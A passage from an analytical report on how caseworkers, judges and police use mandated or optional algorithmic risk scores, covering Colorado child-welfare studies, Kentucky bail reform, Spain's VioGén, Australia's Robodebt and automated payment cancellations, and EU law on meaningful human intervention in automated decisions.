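Douglas County in Colorado imposed a looser duty. Small teams of caseworkers decide which reports to investigate. All of them had to take a three-hour course on the county's risk tool, which also gives a score from 1 to 20. The county told them to discuss each report and reach an assessment before opening the score, then take the score into account. They didn't have to follow it or ask permission to depart from it.

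Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 of these meetings, covering 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the score. The researchers found only two cases in which the score changed the decision, with scores of 16 and 20, and no statistical link between scores and decisions. With so few reports, they could have missed a modest effect, and the staff knew they were being filmed.

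In the transcripts, when the score matched the team's view, staff said something like "makes sense" and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question such a score. Scores in the middle of the scale annoyed staff. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant, which is reasonable because staff can only choose whether or not to investigate.

When the score contradicted the team's judgment, staff explained it away. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed that a family would score 8, learned that the score was 15, and said she was sticking with 8.

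Some of the staff's explanations of the scores were sound. The model used records of past contact with the authorities and nothing from the new report, so its scores could not reflect a new injury or a recent divorce. Others were guesswork. Staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although this model didn't include criminal records. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know where the scores came from. The course had taught them about the tool's main limitation, and they used it to explain nearly every score they disliked.

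Nobody knows which scores were wrong, so it is hard to say whether this counts as good oversight. But a team that keeps its first decision whenever the score conflicts with it will reject the tool's useful corrections along with its errors. It will make the same decisions it would have made without the tool, and will also have spent time on the course.

Unlike the Dutch probation service, Douglas County asked staff for their judgement before showing them the score. This order probably reduced the score's influence on their judgement, perhaps so much that the score no longer had much effect. The study can't confirm this, because no team saw the score before giving its judgement.

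One exchange suggests that even a loose duty to use a tool can become stricter in practice. A team that had decided to close a report worried that a supervisor would reverse the decision "because of the score".

### Kentucky's bail law

Most studies of mandated tools compare a period with no tool to a period with a compulsory one. Kentucky offers a more useful comparison because its courts had used some sort of algorithm in pretrial custody decisions since the 1970s (American Constitution Society, 2018). A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding bail, but they could still decide otherwise.

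Law professor Megan Stevenson evaluated the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants who went free before trial rose only slightly. Perhaps many of those who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased, as one might expect if more people were free.

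In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the site.

In a report for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac calculated that releases among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the recommendations in every case. This shows how much discretion the law left to judges, although the figure isn't directly comparable with the 13 points, which cover releases without bail.

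A before-and-after comparison of Kentucky's law attributes any change in court decisions to the compulsory score, but other things may have changed in the courts at the same time, including through the rest of the law. The later decline is harder to dismiss, because the duty was still in force in 2016 but affected fewer decisions than in 2011.

The same duty had different effects in different places. Cheng and Chouldechova summarise work by Albright, who found that judges in whiter counties were more willing to accept the recommendation to release low-risk defendants. Albright also found that judges overrode recommendations for release without money bail more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones, and concluded that racial gaps widened among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities. The two results may be compatible,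 since Albright looked at particular risk groups, but quoting either alone would be unwise.

Judges have more independence than typical frontline staff, such as hotline workers, and no manager counts their overrides as part of a contract. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan point out that American states have made these instruments advisory. A judge who doesn't follow a recommendation therefore breaks no rule, even where the law requires the judge to look at it.

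### Scores as reasons

Virginia adopted risk scores for sentencing statewide in 2002 and, like Kentucky, hoped to reduce the number of people behind bars. The American Constitution Society reports that many judges ignore the recommendations these tools produce. That finding alone can't show whether sentences would have been different without the scores.

A judge can also use a score without being influenced by it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on a sociologist's interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. In pretrial hearings, the judges invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive conditions, which helped them cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who has already decided to detain someone and then cites a high score appears in the data as having followed the tool. Interviews can't show how common this is, but where it happens,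 the agreement rate exaggerates the tool's influence and the judge gives the defendant a reason other than the real one.

People may also catch errors in one direction more easily than the other. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes research by Bushway and colleagues on Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too light and discount those that were too heavy. Allegheny's hotline staff did the reverse, in a sense, compensating far more for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high.

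Perhaps people check hardest for the mistake they would most regret, which for Allegheny's staff is surely leaving a child in danger. If so, an agency should measure missed dangers and false alarms separately, because a single figure for errors caught would hide the difference between them.

### When staff may ignore the tool

The strongest evidence that a tool can improve casework comes from a county that did not require staff to use it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in another large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams deciding whether to investigate could consult a score from 1 to 20 for a random half or so of the families, but saw no score for the rest. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score, but nobody faced consequences for not looking. The teams noted the score in at least 73% of the discussions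 where it was available.

The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records. Among children whose teams had access to the score, admissions for injuries were 21% lower. An index combining six signs of possible maltreatment was also lower by 0.05 standard deviations, a small but not trivial difference. These teams chose different families to investigate but did not investigate more of them.

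Children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before, so the teams had not simply followed the score. Notes from the discussions suggest that the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together a family's past and left them freer to consider what had changed since the last report.

Random assignment makes this much better evidence than the comparisons from Allegheny or Kentucky, and neither the caseworkers nor the tool's developers controlled the hospital records. But the result for the combined index was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had planned its six parts in advance but not the index itself. The trial is also part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool. I would want to see the result repeated elsewhere before treating the 21% figure as reliable.

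Unlike the usual overview, this county's training had staff work through examples, before the trial, in which the score would be misleading. A child with no history might score low even though the caller had clearly described sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Another child might score high because of a long history, although the new report described nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. This is close to the kind of training the spacecraft experiments suggest, because it shows trainees the specific errors they will meet. But everyone received the same training, so the trial can't show whether it explains the results.

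A similar tool had surprisingly little effect in Douglas County. The teams in the trial opened the score after hearing the report but before deliberating, whereas the Douglas teams opened it after they had largely made up their minds. This may be why the trial teams used the score to direct their attention, while the Douglas teams used it mainly to check whether they had been right. This is only a plausible explanation, because the studies also differed in county, period and method.

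### A tool for mornings only

*Better Together?* is encouraging about optional tools, but evidence from a county in the western United States is less so. From December 2021, the county's case-management system could display a risk score to teams that met in the morning but not to those that met in the afternoon. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this accident to estimate the score's effect. They report that access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk families, had no such effect for high-risk families, and had less effect over time.

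This study is much weaker evidence than the trial. Haim and Vaithianathan present a design that compares how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived. They later explain that unreliable timestamps kept them from telling the sessions apart before then, so that comparison is impossible. The study therefore mostly compares mornings with afternoons once the tool was in place, and the two sessions received different kinds of reports. Morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, which is hard to reconcile with a tool that reduces investigations unless the morning caseload already differed.

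The researchers observed that staff consulted the score more often over time, while its apparent effect on decisions shrank. An agency that tracks only how often staff open a tool could therefore report growing success even as the tool's effect on decisions declines.

The colours on the screen may also have acted as an unintended recommendation. Teams were more likely to investigate families just inside the red "very high" risk band than families just below it in the orange band, although their risk was almost the same. Most of the other boundaries between bands made no clear difference.

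Making a tool compulsory does not ensure that staff use it. The constables and sergeants surveyed in the West Midlands did not regularly use a compulsory dashboard, which was slow. The Colorado teams usually consulted their tool, although they were free to ignore it. Consulting it took little effort because one person read out a number during a meeting that would have taken place anyway.

### Whether a stricter duty would help

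The field studies differ in what they required of staff and in what the researchers could compare.

| Setting | What staff had to do with the score | What researchers compared | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County hotline | See it, and get approval to close the highest-scoring calls | Decisions before and after the tool, and on right and wrong scores | *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* |
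| Douglas County teams | Open it after a first discussion and take it into account | Scores and decisions in recorded meetings | Eiermann and colleagues |
| Kentucky bail decisions | Consider it | Decisions before and after the 2011 law | *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* |
| Colorado trial county | Nothing (managers encouraged use) | Families randomly assigned to have a score or not | Grimon and Mills |
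| County in the western United States | Nothing (managers encouraged use) | Mornings with a score and afternoons without | Haim and Vaithianathan |

No one randomly assigned the duty itself in any of these places. Kentucky provides the closest evidence of what happens when an existing tool becomes compulsory, and the effect there was modest and faded over time. Evidence from Allegheny suggests that decisions change more when staff need someone else's approval to depart from the recommendation. Both comparisons measure how many decisions a mandate changes, but not whether it changes the right ones.

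Haim and Vaithianathan argue that a tool may end up making no difference if staff are free to disregard it. They think agencies should consider a firmer rule, which would presume that every high-risk report needs an investigation unless the team writes down why not. In support, they report that the tool's score predicted which children in their data the authorities later removed from home, whereas the teams' own decisions did not.

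That comparison favours the tool because its developers had trained it to predict removals, while the teams were deciding whether the new report met the legal standard for an investigation and whether a visit would help. Removal also depends partly on what the agency does, since a child whom nobody visits is unlikely to be taken into care.

Grimon and Mills used hospital records instead and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They estimated that teams free to decide after consulting the score would probably have protected children better than a rule forcing them to investigate every child above a certain score, and would have treated Hispanic and low-income families more fairly. The comparison is simulated because the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone. Still, a child's injuries are a better measure of a child-protection decision than the agency's own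 later choices.

The disagreement is about which overrides a stricter rule would prevent. Some teams, like Office B, probably override at random, and requiring them to write reasons would stop them from overriding some correct outputs. But the same rule would also prevent valid corrections by a team like Office A. An agency would need to know which kind of team it has before adopting a stricter rule, and it can't learn this from the agreement rate, which is 95% in both offices.

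## Who is held responsible when a decision causes harm

When a case goes badly wrong, an investigator can quickly see whether the worker followed the tool or overrode it. It takes much longer to find out who chose the tool, who decided what it would leave out, and who set the caseload.

Blame is commonly said to fall on the person nearest the decision, to spread over so many people that nobody answers for it, or to reach the ministers and managers who chose the system. Each account fits some cases, and much depends on how fast the harm becomes public and what powers the investigating body has.

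### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people often blame accidents with automated systems on a human operator who had only limited control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying water, because they thought too much was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in one important tank, and a clogged filter had been causing trouble for weeks. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed it mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that "human error" in such reports generally means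 the operator's error and not the designer's.

Rules, like headlines, can put the blame on the person using an automated system. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, although software controls it for most of a typical flight. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. An agency that calls its tool advisory puts its staff in a similar position, because any decision based on a wrong output is formally the worker's.

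Operators sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its software indicated to the technician that it had not delivered a dose when it had. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the press wrote about a computer mistake. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault. The technician also had no way of knowing anything was wrong, and the machine had plainly not done what its makers intended.

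Molly, the hypothetical social worker, is in a worse position than the technician. A child's death becomes public at once, and she could have sent someone to the house. If the tool gave a low rating because its inputs didn't include the decisive fact, it worked as designed, so no one will later find a fault in the software.

Elish draws on a few accidents and their press coverage, mostly American. She writes about public perceptions, not legal liability. Her examples show that people can blame an operator unfairly, but not how often they do. It is also unclear whether operators see their role as the public does. In the drone-crash experiment on human oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less connected to the crash, but newspaper readers seldom know what choices an operator had.

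### Many hands

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) named a different difficulty, "the problem of many hands". Many officials contribute to a government decision in many ways, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

People often use the phrase "the problem of many hands" to mean that nobody is to blame. Thompson disagreed. He also rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole, because he thought both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each official's act or omission contributed to the result, and whether that official acted freely and knowingly.

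By this test, Molly's share of the responsibility does not shrink because other people also contributed. If she closed a case she thought was dangerous, and was free to do otherwise, she is responsible for closing it. The manager who gave her six minutes per call may be fully responsible for that limit. In practice, somebody has to trace all these contributions, and most forums have neither the time nor the documents to do so. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026), based on 17 interviews about AI in British public services, lists gaps in human accountability as one of the five main challenges for local councils.

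### A negligible rating in Spain

In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband had punched her in the face and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours and entered her answers in VioGén, Spain's national tool for assessing the risk of further partner violence, which rated her risk negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death.

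The New York Times' *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024) describes her case and how the tool worked at the time. An officer interviewed the woman, checked documents and spoke to witnesses, then answered 35 yes-or-no questions. Some answers, such as those about signs that the man was jealous or suicidal, counted for more than others. The tool then put the woman in one of five risk classes, from negligible to extreme. Women in the lower classes mainly got follow-up calls, while those in the higher ones got patrols near their homes and, in extreme cases, round-the-clock protection. Police also had to repeat the assessment within 90 days.

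In 2020, Escarraman's family won a verdict against the state for failing to measure the risk adequately and to protect her. The court held the state legally responsible, rather than the officer who used the tool. But this is the kind of collective answer Thompson distrusted, since it doesn't settle what the officer, the judge or the tool's designers should have done differently. The officer could say that the tool produced the rating, and the judge could say that it came from the police.

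The reasons people might blame the officer are clearer in a later case. Lobna Hemid reported her husband near Madrid in January 2022, after he beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The tool rated her risk as low, and seven weeks later he killed her. According to The New York Times, neighbours who had heard her screams and staff at her children's school said that the police never interviewed them. Police noted in a report that she was tired during questioning and wanted to go home.

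An officer with a free afternoon could have interviewed people at the school, and their answers might have changed the rating. But a Spanish police union said in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. By Thompson's test, the officer's omission may have contributed to the death, but so did the decision to give her that many cases. The public can see the missing interviews much more easily than the staffing plan.

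### What the homicide figures show

The New York Times also examined reports from a Spanish judicial agency covering 98 women whose current or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) at negligible or low risk.

The ratings seem to have carried some information, even though 55 of the 98 women killed had been rated negligible or low. In 2024, the tool put 83% of the 92,000 active cases in those two classes, so about 81 of the 98 women would have come from them if the ratings had nothing to do with danger. On these figures, a woman rated medium or higher was nearly four times as likely to be among those killed as a woman rated negligible or low.

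This estimate is rough too. The 83% describes one moment in 2024, whereas the homicide reports date from 2010 to 2022, and the share of low ratings may have changed. Women with higher ratings also got more protection. If that protection saved lives, the ratings identified danger better than the deaths suggest. Spain's Interior Ministry also objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others.

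Homicide is also so rare that no tool could identify the victims in advance. By the ministry's count, partners killed about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007. When one risk class contains most of the women in the system, some killings will occur in that class even if each woman's risk is small.

The figures for repeat violence are more informative because they cover everyone in a risk class. About 8% of women rated negligible and 14% of those rated low reported being harmed again. To judge the tool, an outsider would also need the rates for the higher classes, the protection each woman received and the number who were attacked but didn't report it. The government has not released comprehensive data or allowed an outside audit. Even without this information, an officer who sends someone home with a "low" rating ought to know that about one in seven women rated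 low reported being harmed again.

Police accept about 95% of the ratings, but that rate doesn't measure how accurate the ratings are. The ministry credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%, but the patrols and other measures that went with the ratings may account for some or all of that drop.

### Robodebt and the staff who stopped checking

The Australian government took years to admit that its Robodebt scheme was unlawful. From 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used the scheme to demand money from people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. According to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023), the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

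The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for 13 fortnights with no income. His yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software treats him as having failed to report that amount in each of the 13. The department demanded repayment unless people could prove the result wrong, sometimes for a period several years earlier. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an independent inquiry, found in July 2023 that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

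According to extracts from the commission's report republished by Self-Employed Australia, frontline compliance officers had previously spoken to recipients, read their files and asked employers for information. Under Robodebt, the tax data were enough to raise a debt, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed them.

Some staff objected to this. In the podcast *The woman who exposed Robodebt*, a former officer named Colleen recalls a 2015 briefing where a manager announced that the department would now average people's income. She and her colleagues had done everything they could to avoid averaging. The podcast reports that management also told compliance officers to stop looking at recipients' files. Johnson (2023) reported on anonymous submissions from frontline staff who said that they and their bosses had known the debts were illegal.

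Training didn't make up for the missing checks. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions between 2014 and 2017, told the commission that staff received no training in how to review a debt based on averaging. He also said that the files no longer contained the debt team's explanation, according to The Qldr's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. The commission recommended a "knowledge college" to train staff, modelled on an academy that the benefits agency had closed, The Canberra Times reported in *Send service delivery bosses to the front line, robodebt royal commission says*.

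These accounts come from people who worked on a disgraced scheme and have reason to remember opposing it. But the accounts agree with each other and with the commission's description of how the work changed. If they are accurate, these officers understood what was wrong with averaging at least as well as the people in charge of it, and their main problem was a lack of power. On Thompson's test, though, someone who knowingly helps to process an unlawful debt still contributes to it. Whether that person is to blame depends on how free they were to refuse, and the anonymous witnesses were still afraid of repercussions in 2023.

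The later investigations concentrated on people much more senior than these officers. This fits Elish's explanation of the Therac-25 case, that the harm emerged slowly enough for investigators to look beyond the operator. Robodebt had also removed most of the operators, and when no officer checked a debt, the person said to owe it had to find the error.

### Consequences for the officials

The commission sent the names of some serving officials to other bodies for investigation. The government's personnel agency then examined 16 current and former public servants, including former heads of agencies. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 of them had broken the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in all. The breaches included carelessness, misleading others and a lack of integrity.

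Two successive heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches, according to ACOSS, an Australian welfare organisation. The other ten officials remained anonymous. Information Age reported that some of them had set deadlines without considering staff capacity or the quality of the work. This finding is unusual because it holds managers responsible for conditions that would make it hard for front-line staff to check a decision properly.

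The four officials who still worked in the public service received only reprimands, fines or demotions. Those who had resigned or retired received no sanction, although ACOSS noted that Campbell and Leon would have to disclose the findings if they sought government work. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commissioner could investigate former agency heads.

A corruption inquiry with a narrower purpose followed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials in another department in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of that other department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no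 corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised work on the proposal.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution, because the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigators concluded that there was too little admissible evidence to refer either case to prosecutors. The Commission could reach its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not hear some of the most important admissions the investigators had obtained.

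It took until 2026, more than ten years after the scheme began, for blame to reach people who had designed and defended the system. Both corruption findings concern what officials told other officials, not the choice to use averaging. This is partly because the commission had to decide whether officials had acted corruptly, and a bad policy isn't necessarily a corrupt one. Officials also deceived the Ombudsman, which kept him from holding them to account properly. In April 2017, he concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it ran for more than two years afterwards.

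### A choice the software left out

The problem of many hands better explains what happened in Australia's job seeker compliance system, where nobody appears to have lied. People on unemployment benefits must apply for jobs and attend appointments, and they can lose their payments if they repeatedly fail to do so. Until April 2022, the law required the government to cancel or reduce the payment of anyone who had persistently failed to meet these requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", and staff also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for instance when a person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

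The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that a staff member decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If she decided there was none, she recorded the failure, and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. The software had not changed and had no step for deciding whether to cancel, and staff did not consider the question themselves. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful.

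The automated decisions affected 964 people before the department paused them in July 2024. Some press reports gave a number ten times as high. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* printed 9,642, which includes the mark for footnote 2 that follows the number in the Ombudsman's report. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) has the correct figure. Another 45 people lost payments automatically after the pause, under a different section of the law.

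The mistake began while the department was drafting the amendment. Its policy team thought the lawyers understood the automated process, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood the new wording. Both the department and Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, believed the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice, so they did not change their procedures. Later quality checks also missed the problem.

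The Commonwealth Ombudsman found fault with both teams, although each could say that it had relied on the other. He wrote that the policy team was responsible for giving the lawyers the information they needed, and that the lawyers should have asked how such a broad new discretion would affect the current process. There had also been a warning in April 2020, when IT staff found an earlier error that affected an estimated 1,165 people. The Ombudsman's approach is close to Thompson's method of asking what each contributor did and could have known, although the Ombudsman applied it to teams and named no individuals.

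He found that the two agencies had acted contrary to law, and did not blame the frontline staff, though they had not made the decision the law gave them. He recommended annual training for staff on how to make a valid decision, including how to use discretion. Such training is worthwhile, but it would not have prevented these cancellations by itself, because a worker who knew about her discretion still could not record a failure without triggering the cancellation. To protect someone's payment, she would have had to accept an excuse she didn't believe.

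Australian law gives one formal answer to the problem of many hands by treating decisions that a computer makes under social security law as decisions of the department's secretary, its most senior official. Someone therefore always has to answer for them, but the secretary is the person least likely to have seen the case. The secretary paused the cancellations, though the Ombudsman criticised the delay between finding the error and stopping them. The Ombudsman released a second report in December 2025, and in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), the secretary accepted the recommendations that applied to her department.

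### How expected blame affects overrides

Blame can affect frontline staff before any inquiry begins, because they can guess which mistakes will get them into trouble.

A simple model shows how this might influence Molly. Let *p* be her estimate of the probability that the tool's output is wrong. *F* is the blame she expects if she follows a wrong output, and *D* is the blame she expects if she departs from a correct one. Departing also takes some effort, *c*, such as writing reasons or finding a supervisor. *F*, *D* and *c* are in the same units.

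If she follows the output, her expected cost is *pF*. If she departs, it is (1 − *p*)*D* + *c*. She therefore departs only if *pF* is larger than (1 − *p*)*D* + *c*, which is the same as:

*p* > (*D* + *c*) / (*F* + *D*)

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Situation | *F* | *D* | *c* | How sure she must be that the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's output largely excuses her, but a mistaken departure doesn't | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | More than 90% |
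| The same, but departing takes no effort | 1 | 4 | 0 | More than 80% |
| The same effort as at first, but she expects little blame for a mistaken departure | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | More than 75% |
| She expects equally heavy blame for either mistake | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | More than about 56% |
| Hardly anyone notices when she follows a wrong output | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | She never departs |

In the top row, Molly would let a rating stand even if she thought it was probably wrong, and in the bottom row she would do so even if she were certain. The bottom-row result occurs whenever the effort of overriding a rating is at least as great as the blame for following a wrong one. This is a realistic danger in child welfare, where an agency may never learn that it closed a case it should have investigated.

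These thresholds can be very different from what the agency needs. Suppose missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Molly should send someone whenever she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that a low rating is wrong. If her own threshold is 90%, she will close every case between 10% and 90%, even though the agency needs those visits made.

The blame she expects probably also depends on the rating. If she overrides a high rating and the child comes to harm, the file will show that she ignored a warning. If she follows a high rating that is wrong, a family gets a visit it didn't need, and few people outside that family will hear about it. She will therefore be very reluctant to override a high rating. This may partly explain why Allegheny County's staff compensated less for scores that were too high, though concern for the children would have had the same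 effect.

Elish's account implies that if the public blames workers even when they followed the tool, *F* is large and workers should be fairly willing to override it. Two researchers who spoke to The New York Times about VioGén disagreed about who is held responsible. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report that covered the system, said that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, said that when the system fails, people call it a human error by whoever should have been monitoring it.

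Both could be right if officers expect the rating to protect them and learn only after a death that it doesn't. Their behaviour depends on what they expect, so a harsh inquiry changes later decisions only if other officers hear about it and think it could happen to them.

The model leaves out a good deal, including that most social workers care about what happens to a child as well as about their own records. This concern would lower Molly's threshold for overriding a low rating. Her estimate of *p* may also be poor. Heavier blame for following wrong outputs would make her override more often, but it would not help her tell which outputs are wrong.

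## What the law asks of the human decision-maker and the agency

In the European Union, strict rules on automated decisions apply when software refuses someone a benefit on its own. Those rules may not apply if a caseworker reviews the refusal and signs it, even if she agrees with the software every time. An agency therefore has a legal reason to keep a caseworker in the process, whether or not she catches any errors.

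### Decisions based solely on automation

The strict rules are in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, Article 22 applies only if a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects or otherwise significantly affects the person. Stopping someone's benefit would qualify, but sending an appointment reminder probably wouldn't.

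Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. A public agency usually needs a law, because someone who depends on a benefit is hardly free to refuse consent. The ban applies whether or not the person objects, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR*. It therefore also protects people who never learn that a tool was involved.

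The scope of the ban depends on how the word "solely" is interpreted. If any human involvement were enough to avoid the ban, an agency could simply have an employee click "accept". Decisions by the Dutch student grants officers of the early 1980s, who in practice pressed a button, would then have fallen outside it.

A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police and other criminal justice authorities, so which law applies to a risk tool can depend on who uses it.

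### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, made this kind of avoidance harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. According to the National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*, SCHUFA argued that its scoring was not a decision because any harm came from the lender's own independent choice.

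The court disagreed. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The referring German court had reported that a low score almost always led to a refusal. As A&O Shearman explains, the judges thought that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA could then say that the lender had decided, and the lender could say that one of its staff had decided, so Article 22 would bind neither.

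The case involved a private company and a loan, so applying it to a mandated tool takes some interpretation. The closest parallel is probably an agency that calculates a score for another body to act on, as Basque police do for judges, though the criminal justice directive would probably govern that example. When an agency's own staff use its tool, the question is again whether their decisions rest solely on automation. The court looked at how far the decision depended on the score, not who formally made it, so a national court could reason the same way about a caseworker who nearly always follows a tool.

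The court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly", and how often staff agree with the score would not settle whether they relied on it strongly. Better evidence would be the instructions staff received, the time they had for each case, and whether they saw the score before forming a view.

### What makes intervention meaningful

The Dutch data protection authority advised the government on software that selects people as possible risks, for instance by picking out benefit files for closer inspection (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). In its view, an agency may use such software without a specific law if a person then assesses, through "meaningful human intervention", whether the selection should have any consequences. The agency must also investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand, guard against it and reassess it periodically.

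A reviewer who meets this standard spares the agency from having to ask parliament for a law. After the legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt wrote about the advice in 2025, members of parliament asked the government about profiling without specific legislation, and two state secretaries, Van Marum and Struycken (2025), answered.

Under the advice quoted by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the inspectorate that examined Dutch probation's risk tools, "meaningful" requires that the official handling a case be able to judge whether the selection was justified in that case. She therefore has to understand how the automated process works and how it influences the final decision. A course that covers only the screens and the override button would not be enough.

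The agency must also be able to prove that human intervention takes place. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, reported that the regulator had raised three serious concerns about its selection tools. The first was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet demonstrate it. The regulator also questioned whether the authority could show that its selection criteria were objective and lawful, and was concerned that it did not regularly check for discrimination.

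In a letter of August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) added the condition that selecting someone as a risk must not automatically have other significant consequences for that person. For example, an agency that holds back a payment while a file waits for review may harm the person before any reviewer opens the file.

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced general guidance in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) after a public consultation. *Response to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (Dutch DPA) Consultation on 'Meaningful Human Intervention'*, a submission on the draft, says the guidance aimed to help organisations avoid breaching Article 22. The guidance warns that people often overestimate how accurate algorithms are. The Dutch inspectorate relied on the guidance when it criticised the probation software for prompting an officer for her final judgement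 immediately after showing her the score.

The *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of the consultation on the guidance, reports that several respondents asked about the guidance's legal status. Others wanted a clearer definition of a "decision" and of when it affects someone significantly. A regulator's guidance can't change the GDPR, and a court may read Article 22 differently. The guidance still has practical weight, because the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid assessed probation's risk tools against it and concluded that they did not meet it.

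### Duties that a reviewer does not remove

Human review can put a decision outside Article 22, but the rest of data protection law still applies. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of privacy risks and ways to reduce them, before an organisation uses profiling of this kind. The Dutch probation service had an assessment for its advisory work as a whole, but that assessment did not mention algorithms. The inspectorate therefore found that all four risk tools breached the GDPR, however carefully officers reviewed the results.

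Equality law also applies even when a person reviews the tool's output. The service removed migration status from OXREC, its general reoffending tool, because using it would have conflicted with the ban on discrimination in the Dutch constitution. But it kept the neighbourhood score and income, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers likely stand-ins for race or nationality. The institute's framework allows such factors only if the agency shows that they substantially improve the tool, that there is no reasonable alternative and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The agency must also monitor the tool continuously.

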